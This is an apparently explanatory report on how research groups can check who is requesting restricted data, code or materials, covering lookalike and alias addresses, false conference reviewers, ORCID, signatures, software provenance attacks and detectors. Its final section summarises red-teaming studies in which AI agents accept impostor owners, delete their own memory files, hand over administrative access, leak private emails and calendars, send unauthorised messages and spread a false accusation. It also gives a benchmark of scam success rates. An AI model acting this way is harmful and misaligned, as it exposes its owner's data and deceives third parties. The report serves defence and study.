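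Online lab meetings usually depend on a link that members forward to one another, and many meeting programs let guests type any name. An impostor who attends with his camera off hears unpublished results. He also learns who is working on what, whose code is broken and when the next deadline falls, which would make his next email more convincing. The host can require members to sign in with their institutional accounts and keep everyone else in a waiting room until the member who invited them confirms the name.

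An impostor can order from a supplier in the group's name or ask the group to send samples to a new address. A courier's confirmation that a parcel reached its address doesn't help if the attacker supplied that address. Duarte should treat a new delivery address like new bank details and call back before she ships anything. The strictest checks apply to the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, since most transfers of them in the United States need government approval in advance.

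### One request for source code

Suppose Duarte also maintains a simulation program that a government laboratory has licensed to her university. Export rules cover its source code, and the licence names the people who may have it. The person impersonating Keogh writes from a lookalike address, says that his copy stopped compiling after an update and that a referee wants new results by Friday, and asks her to email the source folder.

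1. **Data access committee.** It doesn't stop the request, because it decides on data from studies and he has asked for code.
2. **Material transfer agreement.** It doesn't stop the request either, because it normally covers physical materials. For software, the licence does the same job, but only if somebody reads it.
3. **Export-control review.** This can stop the request when the reviewer reads the licence and finds that Keogh is not on it, but Duarte has to refer the request first. If Keogh is on the licence, the reviewer may approve the transfer, and the code goes to the attacker.
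4. **Repository permissions.** They don't stop the request, because Duarte already has access and can attach a copy to her reply. If she offers him access to the repository instead, the administrator gets a chance to ask why Keogh needs a new account.
5. **Adding a new collaborator.** This procedure never starts, because the real Keogh joined the project two years ago.
6. **Admission to online meetings.** It has no part in the request, although an earlier meeting may be where the impostor heard about the update.
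7. **Ordering and shipping.** Nobody ships anything, so no one checks a delivery address.

Only one of the seven procedures is likely to stop the email, and only if Duarte starts it herself. She may not, because she believes she is helping a colleague fix a program he already has. ITPro's *UK AI research is under threat from hostile nations*, on a report from the Alan Turing Institute, says the pressure to publish leaves researchers little incentive to follow security guidance. A rule that depends on a busy researcher remembering it will often fail.

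A call-back and a reviewer can't replace each other, even if the reviewer is diligent. The table shows what happens to the code in three situations.

| What Duarte does | False Keogh; the real one is not on the licence | False Keogh; the real one is on the licence | Real Keogh, not on the licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends it at once | Attacker gets it | Attacker gets it | Keogh gets it without permission |
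| Export-control review only | Stopped | Attacker gets it | Stopped |
| Call-back only | Stopped | Stopped | Keogh gets it without permission |
| Both | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |

### Who bears the cost of checking

Stricter checks will be harder for some researchers to pass than for others. A colleague who can vouch for you, a phone number on a staff page and an office that signs contracts all help, but a doctoral student at a small university may have none of these.

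Researchers in the Global South (roughly Africa, Latin America and most of Asia) already have more trouble getting data. Ibrahim and colleagues surveyed 376 researchers in 76 countries. Among those who had asked for data "available upon request", 15% in the Global South said they got it more than half the time, compared with 34% in richer regions. In the Global South, 17% had changed a student's thesis topic because they couldn't get data, compared with 8% elsewhere. Further checks could lead to more abandoned projects.

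Junior researchers also change jobs and addresses often. Müller and colleagues were less likely to get a reply when they wrote to the address printed in a paper, and they think staff turnover is one reason. A group that trusted only printed addresses would turn away many genuine authors whose addresses had changed.

Suspicion may also fall on particular nationalities. Acciai and colleagues think stereotypes about trustworthiness probably explain why requests from people with Chinese names got a lower response, and that public argument over alleged Chinese theft of intellectual property may have strengthened those stereotypes. Cases like Song's could increase the suspicion. But Song allegedly posed as US-based researchers, so a recipient who distrusted Chinese names would have accepted his emails while turning away honest students from China.

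The best reply to these objections is to base the check on the item requested, not on who asks for it. Anyone can download a published dataset without giving a name, and everyone who requests a licensed program goes through the same check, including famous professors and the group's own leader. Most outsiders would be better off, because a public download link doesn't depend on anyone replying, while authors answered only about one in seven of Ibrahim and colleagues' requests. It is also more secure, since an attacker gains nothing by using an impressive name.

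Even when the rule for requesting restricted items is the same for everyone, some people can find it harder to satisfy. For example, a data archive may require an institution's signature when the applicant's university has no official who handles such things. The research group can make its checks easier by finding the phone number for a verification call itself, or by calling at an hour that suits the other person's time zone. It can also offer something that needs no check, such as a summary table or artificial data with the same structure as the real records. Sometimes it can run the requester's analysis on its own computers and send back the results after checking that they don't identify anyone.

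Groups may also be tempted to label everything restricted, since refusing a request rarely gets anyone into trouble. To prevent this, whoever labels an item as restricted should have to name the licence, agreement, law or ethics approval that restricts it. Unpublished work is the exception, but its label should have an end date, such as the day the paper appears.

### A short release procedure

The group first needs to list its data, code and materials, which it can do in an afternoon. It labels each item public or restricted, and for each restricted item it records an owner, a deputy and the document that restricts it. Unpublished work counts as restricted until the group agrees to share it. Public items should go into a public archive so that members have a link to send.

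When a request arrives, the person who receives it does the following.

1. **Look up the item.** If it is public, send the link and stop there. The requester's name doesn't matter. If the item is not on the list, treat it as restricted until the group leader or a deputy has decided.

2. **Confirm who is asking.** For a restricted item, call back through a second channel. If the requester is a stranger, find their supervisor or department through the institution's own website and ask whether the request is genuine.

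3. **Check whether they may have it.** The owner reads the document that restricts the item and decides whether it covers this person, this purpose and this country. If the document requires a committee, a contract or an export-control review, the owner starts it. The owner must be someone other than the person who made the call.

4. **Release only what they need.** Give a named account access to the specific files, with an end date, and don't attach the files to an email. Open the package before sharing it and look for passwords, other partners' data and old versions. For physical materials, confirm the delivery address in the call.

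5. **Write it down.** To the record of the call, add the item and version, the recipient and the document that allowed the release.

6. **Answer everyone.** Reply within a week, including when the answer is no, and give the reason and any alternative. A polite refusal costs an honest student less than a month of silence.

A student who writes from a Gmail account to ask for the study's published summary data gets a link within a minute, whoever they are. Someone impersonating Keogh to get the source code fails at step 2, because the real Keogh knows nothing about the request. The real Keogh would pass step 2 but fail step 3 if the licence doesn't name him.

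The procedure won't stop a researcher with a real post and a plausible project who intends to pass the data to somebody else, because a call to their university would confirm everything they said. Only the limits in step 4 and the record in step 5 reduce the damage. The group will know from the record exactly which files the person received.

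## Proving who a researcher is and where a file came from

Duarte can check a stranger by looking up their department's number and calling it, but a conference that recruits thousands of reviewers in a few days can't. It relies instead on evidence that software can check, most often a university email address, and some impostors have learned to supply such evidence.

### The false reviewers at OpenReview

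OpenReview is a nonprofit platform that runs peer review for more than 2,000 conferences and workshops, including most of the leading ones in AI. *Identity Theft in AI Conference Peer Review* (Shah, Bok and colleagues, 2025) describes investigations by OpenReview staff in early 2024 and April 2025. The staff found 94 reviewer profiles with false identities, created by researchers who wanted to review their own papers.

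1. The dishonest researcher signs up as a reviewer in someone else's name, with that person's post and publications, but gives an email address that he controls himself.
2. The organisers check whether the publication record is good enough. It is, because it belongs to a real scientist.
3. He asks to review his own paper, or adjusts the false profile until the matching software assigns the paper to him.
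4. He writes a favourable review.

Some people ran several false profiles at once, and others traded reviews with accomplices.

OpenReview had sent a confirmation link to all 94 addresses, and in every case somebody had clicked it. Of these addresses, 92 were at reputable universities and two used the domains of defunct institutions. Many of the impostors had used an email alias, an extra address that delivers to an existing mailbox. Universities commonly let members and visitors create their own. A visitor at Keogh's university could add martin.keogh@northlab.example to her mailbox and receive the confirmation link there, and the address's domain would match Keogh's real employer.

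An alias like this is a lookalike address on the genuine domain, so it also passes the mail-server checks that detect forged senders. Shah and colleagues warn that attackers could use aliases for phishing too. If Duarte received a message from one, the only clue would be the unfamiliar part before the @ sign or a first-contact label.

Staff found the 94 profiles only after a great deal of work, so the true number may be higher. Shah and colleagues know of no similar investigation at other platforms. They also point out that many conferences import last year's reviewers automatically, so an impostor who gets in once may be invited back every year. A research group that copies its old mailing list into a new project takes the same risk.

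Their proposals for conferences and journals include these:

- Check that a reviewer uses the same email address or account that published the papers they claim.
- Look closely at profiles created shortly before a deadline.
- Make profiles public, so that colleagues can spot a false one.
- Let established researchers vouch for newcomers, with consequences if the newcomer turns out to be false.

They also ask universities to watch for aliases that resemble another member's name and to let outsiders verify who owns an address. OpenReview has adopted several of the recommendations. The link to earlier papers looks like the strongest check, because an impostor has to control something the real person used years ago. It is also the check that honest researchers will fail most often, since they change jobs and lose their old addresses.

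### What an ORCID identifier proves

ORCID is a nonprofit registry that gives researchers a 16-digit identifier, so that two people called Martin Keogh don't get credit for each other's papers. It was not designed to check identities. To register, a person needs only a given name, an email address and a password. ORCID holds no passport numbers or dates of birth, and it does not correct false statements in a record itself, although it has a procedure for disputes. Anyone could therefore open a record in another researcher's name and list that researcher's job and papers.

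However, each entry in an ORCID record shows who added it. If Keogh's university or publisher added an entry, ORCID calls it a trust marker. PhysioNet, which distributes medical datasets such as the hospital records in MIMIC, looks for these markers when it reviews applicants, according to its *Trust Markers with ORCID* (2022).

Institutions add few of the affiliations on ORCID records. SCImago Lab's *Institution-Asserted ORCID Affiliations as Indicators of Research Performance and Institutional Standing* (2026) analyses ORCID's public data for 2024. Institutions had added 316,085 of the 12.9 million affiliations, or about 2.5%, and researchers had typed in nearly all the rest. Among institutions in SCImago's rankings, the average share added by the institution was 1.71% in the top quarter and 0.24% in the bottom quarter. The lack of an institution-added affiliation is therefore weak evidence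 against anyone, and a group that required one would mostly turn away people from less prominent universities.

ORCID also lets researchers display the domain of a university email address they have confirmed. When it introduced the option, it reported about 2.9 million active records with such a domain, although most of the domains were hidden by default. But OpenReview's impostors had confirmed university addresses, so someone with an alias could get this marker too.

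An ORCID identifier at the bottom of an email doesn't prove who sent it, because anyone can copy one from a paper. But if a data archive asks someone claiming to be Keogh to sign in through ORCID, it learns which record that person controls, and Duarte can compare that record's identifier with the one printed on papers Keogh and Duarte wrote together. If the two match, an impostor would have had to break into Keogh's ORCID account.

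### Vouching at arXiv

arXiv, the preprint server where many physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post their papers, used to accept an address at a reputable institution as sufficient for a first submission. Since 21 January 2026 a newcomer has needed the endorsement of an established arXiv author in the same field. Library Learning Space (2026) reports that arXiv wants to stem a rise in fraudulent submissions, many of them written with AI. The mathematics section still endorses some people automatically, but *Math Endorsement* requires both an institutional address and a claim to a paper that a co-author submitted.

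The newcomer sends the endorser a six-character code, which the endorser enters on a form. arXiv asks endorsers either to know the person or to see the paper. An endorser who has only seen the paper can judge whether it belongs in the field, but can't tell whether the author is using a real name. arXiv also keeps endorsements private, so Duarte could not find out who had vouched for a stranger and ask them. A preprint in someone's name is therefore poor evidence of who is writing to her.

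Vouching can work better inside a collaboration, where members can ask each other how they know a person. How they know the person matters more than how many of them vouch. If three members all know "Dr Lind" through the same email thread, they have only one piece of evidence, which Dr Lind supplied. A group should record who vouched for each newcomer and whether the two had met. It should also expect impostors to ask for vouching, since a polite endorsement request from a junior stranger is an ordinary email.

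### The publishers' framework

Journals have the same problem as conferences, and STM, the trade association of scientific publishers, set up a working group on it in late 2023. Its report *Trusted Identity in Academic Publishing* (2024) separates confidence that a real, identifiable person controls an account from confidence that this person is a genuine researcher. A passport check helps only with the first. If it had to choose, STM would prefer a verified identity without a track record to an impressive record that nobody can tie to a person, because a verified person can be held to account.

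The report includes a survey in which 12 publishers gave their best guesses about how impostors get into editorial systems. They ranked invented webmail addresses as the most common method and stolen university accounts eighth out of ten. STM concluded from this that requiring a confirmed institutional identity would be one defense against fraud. OpenReview's experience is a reason for caution, since impostors can switch to whatever kind of address the checker trusts.

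STM released a draft of its Researcher Identity Verification Framework in March 2025. It advises publishers to judge how risky each role is and then offer several ways for people to verify their identity. Northover's slides on the framework, *Trusted Identity in Academic Publishing*, list signing in through one's institution, a confirmed institutional email address, ORCID with trust markers, a check of official documents, and a phone or video call. A generic webmail address alone is not enough. Publishers decide whether to adopt any of the framework.

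Lloyd (2026), a member of the working group, writes in *Moving from Identifier to Identity for Researchers* that "relatively little has changed to date" and that most editorial platforms still accept personal email addresses as proof of identity. *Safeguarding Scholarly Communication* (STM, June 2026) lists identity verification among the tools still in development. There has been some progress on related problems. In January, Silverchair (2026) announced a partnership with Digital Science to build author checks into ScholarOne, a system that journals use to handle manuscripts.

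Lloyd argues for small steps, such as sending a confirmation code to every address and repeating this from time to time. Most of the fraud comes from paper mills, businesses that sell fabricated papers and depend on creating identities in bulk for almost nothing. Even a little extra cost per identity could make them unprofitable. This is a good argument about paper mills, but it doesn't apply to an attacker who wants one dataset from Duarte, because that attacker needs only one identity and can spend a week on it.

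Lloyd also wants equivalent routes for early-career and unaffiliated researchers, so that publishers don't exclude them while trying to prevent fraud. Shillum, Petro and Demeranville, who work for ORCID, go further in *How PIDs Demonstrate Identity*. They argue that letting researchers demonstrate who they are through trust markers is better for research integrity than verifying them.

None of this protects Duarte from a false editor who emails her, because the journal's checks take place inside its own system. If a supposed editor asks for a confidential manuscript, she should log in to the journal's site at the address she normally uses and look for the request there.

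### How a digital signature works

Unlike the checks so far, which apply to people and accounts, a digital signature applies to a particular file or message. It uses a pair of linked numbers called keys. Suppose Keogh wants to send Duarte a data file that she can confirm came from him.

1. Keogh's computer creates the two keys. He keeps the private key secret and gives Duarte the public key.
2. His computer puts the file through a hash function, which reduces a file of any size to a short number called a digest. If anybody changes one character of the file, the digest changes too.
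3. The computer combines the digest with the private key to produce the signature, and Keogh sends the file and the signature together.
4. Duarte's computer calculates the digest of the file she received. It then uses Keogh's public key to check that the signature fits that digest.

Very small numbers show the arithmetic of one widely used method, RSA. Keogh's public key is the pair 3 and 33, and his private key is 7. Suppose the digest of his file is 4. To sign, his computer raises 4 to the power 7 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33:

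4⁷ = 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16

The signature is 16. Duarte's computer raises it to the power 3, from the public key, and divides by the same 33:

16³ = 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4

This equals the digest, so the signature is valid. If someone had altered the file in transit and its digest were now 5, the numbers would not match. An attacker could work out the private key in this example because 33 is easy to factor into 3 × 11. Real keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, which nobody is publicly known to have factored.

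DKIM and passkeys use the same idea. A DKIM key belongs to a mail system, and a passkey belongs to a person's device. In every case, a valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this content.

### Signed email

The S/MIME standard lets people sign their email, and programs such as Outlook support it. Each user has a certificate, in which an authority states that a public key belongs to that user's address. *SoK* (2018), a review of secure email, notes that any organisation can act as its own authority, and that this suits internal email at companies and governments. A collaboration across five universities has no shared authority, so its members must buy certificates or arrange to accept one another's.

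Few people use S/MIME to sign their email. In the survey reported in *Secure Email* (2021), 64% of participants had never heard of it and 18% used it. Many said that the people they wrote to didn't use it, and 28% saw the price of a trustworthy certificate as an obstacle.

Unlike most defences, signed email can expose an account takeover. If Keogh's private key exists only on his laptop, an intruder who reads his mail through a browser with a stolen password can't sign anything. This protection is lost if the mail provider stores the key and signs whatever leaves the account. It also depends on Duarte noticing when a signature is missing, which people are bad at.

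A signature doesn't help against a lookalike address either. The simplest certificates confirm only that the applicant controls a mailbox, so whoever controls m.keogh@north-lab.example can get one and sign messages with it. *The Value of User-Visible Internet Cryptography* (2013) concludes that signed email has no real value unless users have good reason to fear forgery and have had a chance to confirm the certificates, ideally face to face. Two people who regularly exchange restricted files might meet both conditions. For a whole consortium, calling a saved phone number works better and is less trouble.

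### Signed code changes

Most research software is stored in Git, a program that records each change to the code as a "commit", along with its author's name and email address. Git takes the name and address from the settings on the committer's own computer, and nobody checks them. Sharma and Kancherla (2025) explain in *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* how an attacker can exploit this by copying a developer's address from a project's public history, entering it in his own settings and uploading a change. GitHub matches the address to the developer's account and displays the developer as the author, without notifying the developer. In 2021, someone used the names of real developers to add malicious changes to the code of PHP, a programming language used by many websites.

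An attacker who puts a developer's name on a commit still needs permission to upload it, or a maintainer who accepts it because of the name. Signatures prevent the second. GitHub puts a "Verified" badge on commits whose signature matches a key registered to the account. Developers can also switch on "vigilant mode", which marks every unsigned commit in their name as "Unverified", including their own commits that they forgot to sign.

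Sharma and Kancherla examined commits to 60 popular projects over five years, leaving out those made by bots or through GitHub's website. About 10% were verified, including 28.35% in security projects but only 2.55% in machine-learning projects, which are closer to what most research groups write.

Mockus (2026), in *Claimed or Attested?*, found signatures on 17.59% of 5.87 billion public commits, but most of these signatures have little to do with individual developers. GitHub signs changes that people make on its website, and its key and one other platform key account for 95.9% of the links between authors and keys. Only 0.74% of authors had signed with a personal key. A platform's signature shows that somebody was logged in to the account, but an intruder would get the same signature.

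Even a personal key may not identify one person. Mockus looked at 32,192 pairs of names that shared a key but that an existing database treated as different people. In 72% of them, nothing else connected the two names, and he concludes that each of these pairs was two people sharing a key. Signing takes a research group little effort, because recent versions of Git accept the SSH keys that many members already use to log in to a computing cluster. Signing should come after passkeys and a required second approval, which control who can change the code.

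### Signed releases

Researchers also install thousands of packages written by strangers, mostly from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. An attacker who takes over a maintainer's account can publish a malicious version under the maintainer's name. On 31 March 2026 this happened to axios, a widely used JavaScript package.

Some software releases now carry provenance, a signed record of the project they came from and the automated process that built them. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, found it on 43% of sampled npm packages and 40% of sampled PyPI packages. The samples cover packages with regular releases, so the share among all packages is probably lower.

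Provenance could expose a thief who uploads by hand, because his release would lack the usual record. The package manager pnpm has an optional rule that refuses any version with weaker evidence than an earlier one. Santos-Grueiro replayed the rule on 41 malicious releases from 12 past attacks, and it flagged 17. With the access they had, the attackers could have got 15 of those through by adding the missing evidence. The rule also blocked 7.6% of recently updated packages, mostly because honest maintainers had published a fix to an older version by hand, which can look the same in the records as a thief's upload.

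A strict one-day delay before installing any new release would have done better, keeping out 36 of the 41. This works only because somebody else finds the malicious version within the day, but a group can set it up with one line in a settings file.

Attackers have also obtained genuine provenance records for malicious files. In May 2026, 84 malicious packages appeared under the identity of TanStack, a set of web-programming tools. SLSA's *Mini Shai Hulud* (2026), from the body behind a leading provenance standard, explains that the attacker planted code in temporary files that the project's own release process reused. That code stole the process's login token and published the packages with valid records pointing to the correct project. A few weeks later, more than 30 packages from Red Hat, a large software company, carried a program that steals passwords and keys. According to BoostSecurity's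 *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch*, the attacker used a maintainer's account to add a counterfeit release process to the project, and the provenance was again valid.

Signatures remain useful when a file changes hands several times. Kalu and Davis (2025), in *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters*, argue that a registry's security stops protecting a file once somebody copies it elsewhere, whereas a signature travels with the file. Likewise, if Keogh signs a dataset and a third partner passes it to Duarte, she can check that it is still the file Keogh signed, whatever has happened on that partner's server.

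### Content credentials for images, audio and video

Content credentials apply the same method to media files. The standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021. A camera or editing program attaches a signed record of how it made or changed the file, together with a digest of the content. A program that later edits the file can add its own signed entry that refers to the first.

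The signature normally identifies a device or program, not a person. Google's Pixel 10 phones, for instance, attach credentials to every photo from their built-in camera app. Duarte could use them to learn what kind of phone took a picture, but not who was holding it. A device can also sign an image it didn't take. In 2025 Nikon suspended its credentials service and revoked the certificates after a user got a Z6III camera to sign an image from another camera.

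In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with content credentials to eight social platforms, and only YouTube gave viewers any notice that it wasn't real. Most genuine recordings also lack credentials, so Duarte can't conclude anything from their absence. Credentials wouldn't have helped the Arup employee either, who had no file to inspect. They are more promising for a group that publishes images or recordings and wants others to be able to trace them.

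### What a valid signature leaves open

Suppose Duarte receives a file with a valid signature from "Martin Keogh". She still needs to know whether the key was his when she first accepted it, whether someone has stolen it since, and whether he was entitled to do what he signed.

Researchers can use messaging apps to study how people prove who they are. Signal and WhatsApp encrypt messages with each user's keys, and derive a 60-digit number from the keys of the two people in a chat. If both phones show the same number, nobody has inserted a false key between them. The two users can compare numbers by reading the digits aloud or scanning a code from each other's screens.

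Without guidance, most people fail to compare keys correctly. In 2016, Svenja Schröder and colleagues simulated an attack on 28 computer science students using Signal, and 21 failed to compare keys correctly. The next year, Elham Vaziripour and colleagues asked 36 pairs of people to make sure they were really talking to each other on WhatsApp, Viber or Facebook Messenger. Only 14% found and completed the comparison when told only about the threats. When the researchers also explained why the comparison mattered, 79% did, although it took them a long time.

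The format of a key code also affects how often people notice a false one. Joshua Tan and colleagues had 661 people compare codes in eight formats, and included a false code that resembled the true one. The attacks succeeded 6% of the time with the best format and 72% with the worst. In an experiment by Sergej Dechand and colleagues, 1,047 participants caught most false codes when the code appeared as sentences. Plain digits also did better than the mixture of digits and letters that many security programs display.

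The apps have improved since, and WhatsApp and Apple's iMessage can now check keys automatically against a public log. But these checks only confirm that a key belongs to an account. If an impostor opens a Signal account as "Martin Keogh", his safety number will match Duarte's, because she is talking to the impostor's account. She has to compare numbers with the real Keogh, most easily at a project meeting, where scanning a code takes a few seconds. After that, the app warns her when Keogh's key changes. Usually he will have a new phone, but she should treat the warning as she would a new contact address and ring him.

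Theft is harder to notice because a stolen key produces valid signatures. The attackers in the TanStack case didn't need to steal a long-term key, since they could use the project's identity for a few minutes. Keeping a private key on a hardware security key makes it very hard to copy, though malware on the owner's computer may still get the device to sign something. Owners who lose a key also have to report it, and the news has to reach everyone who relies on that key.

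A valid signature doesn't prove that the signer is entitled to what they request. Even a properly signed request from Keogh would not make him one of the hospital's four analysts. Santos-Grueiro makes a similar point about software, noting that the records show how someone published a release but can't establish whether the maintainer authorised it.

### Detectors of AI text and cloned voices

A group might prefer software that detects whether an email or voice came from AI. For text, the best detectors have become accurate. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago tested four in 2025 and found that Pangram, a commercial product, almost never mistook human text for AI text or the reverse, even in passages of 50 words or fewer, while a free detector did far worse.

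The trouble is that accuracy here doesn't help much, because many honest researchers use AI to polish their English. Take the invented group from earlier, which receives 400 unusual requests a year, four of them false. Suppose AI helped to write a quarter of the genuine requests and all four false ones. A perfect detector would flag:

396 × 25% = 99 genuine requests, and 4 false ones

Only about one in 26 flags would point to an impostor. The 99 people wrongly flagged would include many who write in a second language and already have more trouble getting replies. An impostor who writes his own emails, as the Russian group may have done, would not be flagged.

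A cloned voice is more suspicious than polished prose, since Keogh has little reason to ring Duarte with a copy of his own voice. But voice detectors are less reliable. Deepfake-Eval-2024, a 2025 benchmark, used fakes that had circulated online in 2024 to test detectors that had done well on older laboratory sets. The open-source audio detectors' scores fell by 48%. On the scale used, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, so a drop that size would take even a perfect detector down to 0.52. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts. The clone experiments found that people listening by ear also do poorly.

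A valid signature from a key that Duarte has checked is strong evidence of who sent a message, but most genuine messages don't have one. A detector can be run on almost any message, but it tests how the message was produced, not who sent it, so a clean result doesn't replace a call-back.

The costs below are rough estimates for a group of about 20.

| Tool | What it proves | Cost to the group | Impersonation that passes it |
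|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed university address | Someone controls a mailbox at that university | Almost none | An alias in a colleague's name; account takeover |
| ORCID login | Someone controls that ORCID record | A few minutes per person | A new record in a colleague's name, unless someone compares it with earlier papers; a stolen ORCID password |
| Vouching | A named person accepts the newcomer | A conversation and a note | An impostor whom the voucher knows only by email |
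| Check of official documents | The person matches an identity document | A fee per check, and some intrusion | Forged documents; a real person with a false research record |
| Signed email | The holder of a private key signed the message | Certificates and set-up for every member | A lookalike address with its own certificate; a stolen key |
| Signed code changes | The holder of a registered key signed the change | Under an hour per member | An intruder who adds a key to the account |
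| Provenance on releases | A particular project's process built the package | Little for users; some set-up for authors | An attacker who controls the project's release process |
| Content credentials | A particular device or program signed the file | Suitable cameras or software | A genuine recording with a false story; any live call |
| Comparing keys in a messaging app | Both people hold the keys that the app shows | Seconds, if they meet | An impostor's own account, if nobody compares in person |
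| AI-text detector | AI probably wrote the text | A subscription, and many false leads | An impostor who writes his own messages |
| Voice-clone detector | The voice is probably artificial | A subscription, and unreliable results | A good or unfamiliar clone; a human mimic |

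## Setting limits for AI assistants that act for researchers

The checks described so far assume that a person wrote each request and that a person will read it. Some researchers now leave both tasks to an AI assistant, an AI agent with access to its owner's accounts. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (Chugh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes how a professor and his student work. The professor gets daily research updates from OpenClaw, a free program that connects a language model to email, chat and files. When he has a question, the student asks another AI to answer it, edits the answer and sends it back. They expect the two programs to talk to each other directly soon.

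If Duarte's assistant can read her mail, open the data store and reply to colleagues, someone impersonating Keogh may only need to convince the assistant. Duarte might not learn of the request until the assistant has sent the file.

### Messages the account holder never saw

An assistant may also write to people its user didn't mean to contact. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues, 2026) tested this with invented people and businesses. In some tasks the user hinted at a message without authorising one, for example by saying "see what Dana thinks" about an unfinished draft. The assistant was supposed to ask before sending anything. With only a one-sentence instruction to act for the user, GLM 5.3 Flash broke this rule in 55% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 35% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 32%. The tasks were designed to elicit this mistake, so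 the rates in everyday use are probably much lower.

If Keogh's assistant did this, Duarte would receive a request from Keogh's real address, and it would pass the same automatic checks as mail from a hijacked account. An impostor who persuaded the assistant to write to her would get much of the benefit of an account takeover without logging in, so Keogh's passkey would not stop the impostor.

If Duarte calls back and Keogh says he didn't write the message, an intruder may be in Keogh's account, or his assistant may have sent it. Keogh should check the assistant's log and treat the account as hijacked until he finds the explanation. If he says "that'll be my assistant", he is guessing and hasn't confirmed the request, so Duarte should ask whether Keogh himself wants the file.

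### Impersonating an agent's owner

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026) describes a two-week test in which twenty AI researchers tried to make a set of agents misbehave. The agents ran on OpenClaw, with either Kimi K2.5 or Claude Opus 4.6 as the language model. Each had an owner, an email account, files and access to the chat service Discord.

In one test, a researcher emailed two agents, Doug and Mira, and claimed to be their owner. He said an impostor had taken over the owner's email and Discord accounts, and asked them to stop listening to that person. Both refused. They then asked their real owner to confirm his identity on Discord, one of the accounts the researcher had said was compromised. The owner replied that he was still himself, and they accepted this as proof.

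They happened to be right, but a thief using the account would have given the same answer. Doug and Mira also reassured each other, but both relied on the same account. When the researcher offered other proof, such as a photograph, they rejected it because he controlled it. That was sensible, but it left them no way to recognise an owner who really had lost his accounts. An owner should therefore set up a separate way to confirm instructions, such as a code from a security key, before anything goes wrong.

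Several researchers tried to pose as the owner of an agent named Ash before one succeeded. That researcher changed a Discord display name to match the owner's, much as an email impersonator uses a lookalike address. In the channel where Ash had already refused the researcher's requests, it noticed that the account's permanent ID was wrong. In a new private conversation, Ash had no record of those refusals and accepted the name. It then deleted its own memory files and let the researcher reassign administrative access.

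A later test used the same method to get Ash to spread a false accusation against a named person. Ash emailed everyone on its contact list, and several people asked about the message within minutes. In a collaboration, one deceived assistant could send an impostor's story to every partner from an address they all knew.

Many requests succeeded without any impersonation. The agents did most of what people other than their owners asked, provided it didn't look harmful. One gave a researcher a list of 124 emails and then the full text of nine that had nothing to do with him. Another refused to reveal a social security number in an email, but disclosed it when asked to forward the whole email. A limit on which mailboxes and folders an assistant can open would apply however a request is worded.

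The agents also resisted some attacks. They refused to forge a sender's address, alter stored emails or pass disguised instructions to other agents. In one case, Doug refused a researcher's request to move a file, but Mira agreed to it. When they discussed the request, Doug pointed out that the same person had approached both of them, and Mira adopted the stricter policy. A shared reporting channel likewise lets people see when someone has approached several of them.

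Shapira and colleagues set out to find weaknesses, so their cases can't show how often agents fail. The software was also at an early stage.

### Harmless questions that add up

The calendar experiment by Chugh and colleagues shows how an attacker can avoid asking any single suspicious question. Agents representing a fictional professor and her students arranged meetings. All the agents used GPT-5.4, except in some runs, where one used Claude Opus 4.8. An adversary got several students' agents to each ask when the professor was free on a different weekday, then combined the answers.

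In every run, the professor's agent disclosed her availability and named the events in her calendar. Some attempts to reconstruct her full week failed, but only because of mistakes in relaying and recording the answers.

No single question would have triggered a call-back. But an impostor can learn from a calendar when Keogh will be unreachable and which site visit to mention. He could also spread his questions across a collaboration, asking one member's assistant who manages the data and another's when that person is away. A sensible rule is for assistants to say only whether their owner is free at a proposed time, and to log who asked. The log would have to be short to be useful, because agents in this study sometimes exchanged more than a hundred messages to book one meeting.

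Other experiments tested false statements and pressure. When one agent falsely told another that an existing appointment had been cancelled, the second often changed its calendar, sometimes after noting that nobody had verified the claim. The models refused direct instructions to lie, but they passed on false statements that a dishonest user presented as fact. A colleague's real agent may therefore send a false message without doing anything wrong. Threats to report the professor for discrimination also changed her agent's decisions in some runs.

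In another test, a student asked a mutual acquaintance to host a gathering, invite a particular person and hide the student's involvement. This failed more often, because agents frequently refused to send the request or never invited the target. In one successful run, the acquaintance's agent kept the secret and the target accepted. In another run, Claude was the go-between and told the target who was behind the invitation.

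### How often assistants fall for impostors

In *SEA*, a benchmark published in November, He, Han and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI assistants fall for impostors. They wrote 320 tasks with advice from anti-fraud specialists, half in Chinese and half in English. The tasks cover eight areas of life, including payments, work, travel and social media, and use more than 30 simulated apps. In each task, GPT-5.4 plays an impostor who exchanges messages with the assistant and typically asks for a small sum before asking for more. The attack succeeds if the assistant makes an unauthorised payment or gives away sensitive information such as a password.

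| Model | Attacks that succeeded, Chinese tasks | Attacks that succeeded, English tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 43.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | 40.6% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 36.2% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 52.5% | 38.8% |
| MiniMax 2.7 | 58.1% | 39.4% |
| GLM-5 | 61.8% | 53.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 75.0% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 75.6% | 75.0% |
| Seed 2.0 | 79.4% | 94.4% |
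| Qwen3-8B | 84.3% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 38.8% | 41.3% |

Even the lowest rate is high for a group with several assistants. If five members each had an assistant that failed 16.9% of the time, independently of the others, at least one would fail about 60% of the time.

Assistants built on the same model would probably fail on the same messages, which would lower the figure. But an attacker could practise on a copy of that model first.

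The workplace tasks are the most similar to a research group's situation. Attacks in these tasks succeeded 31.7% of the time in Chinese and 65.0% in English. The tasks involved money and passwords more than data, so the results are only a rough guide to how an assistant would handle a request for a file.

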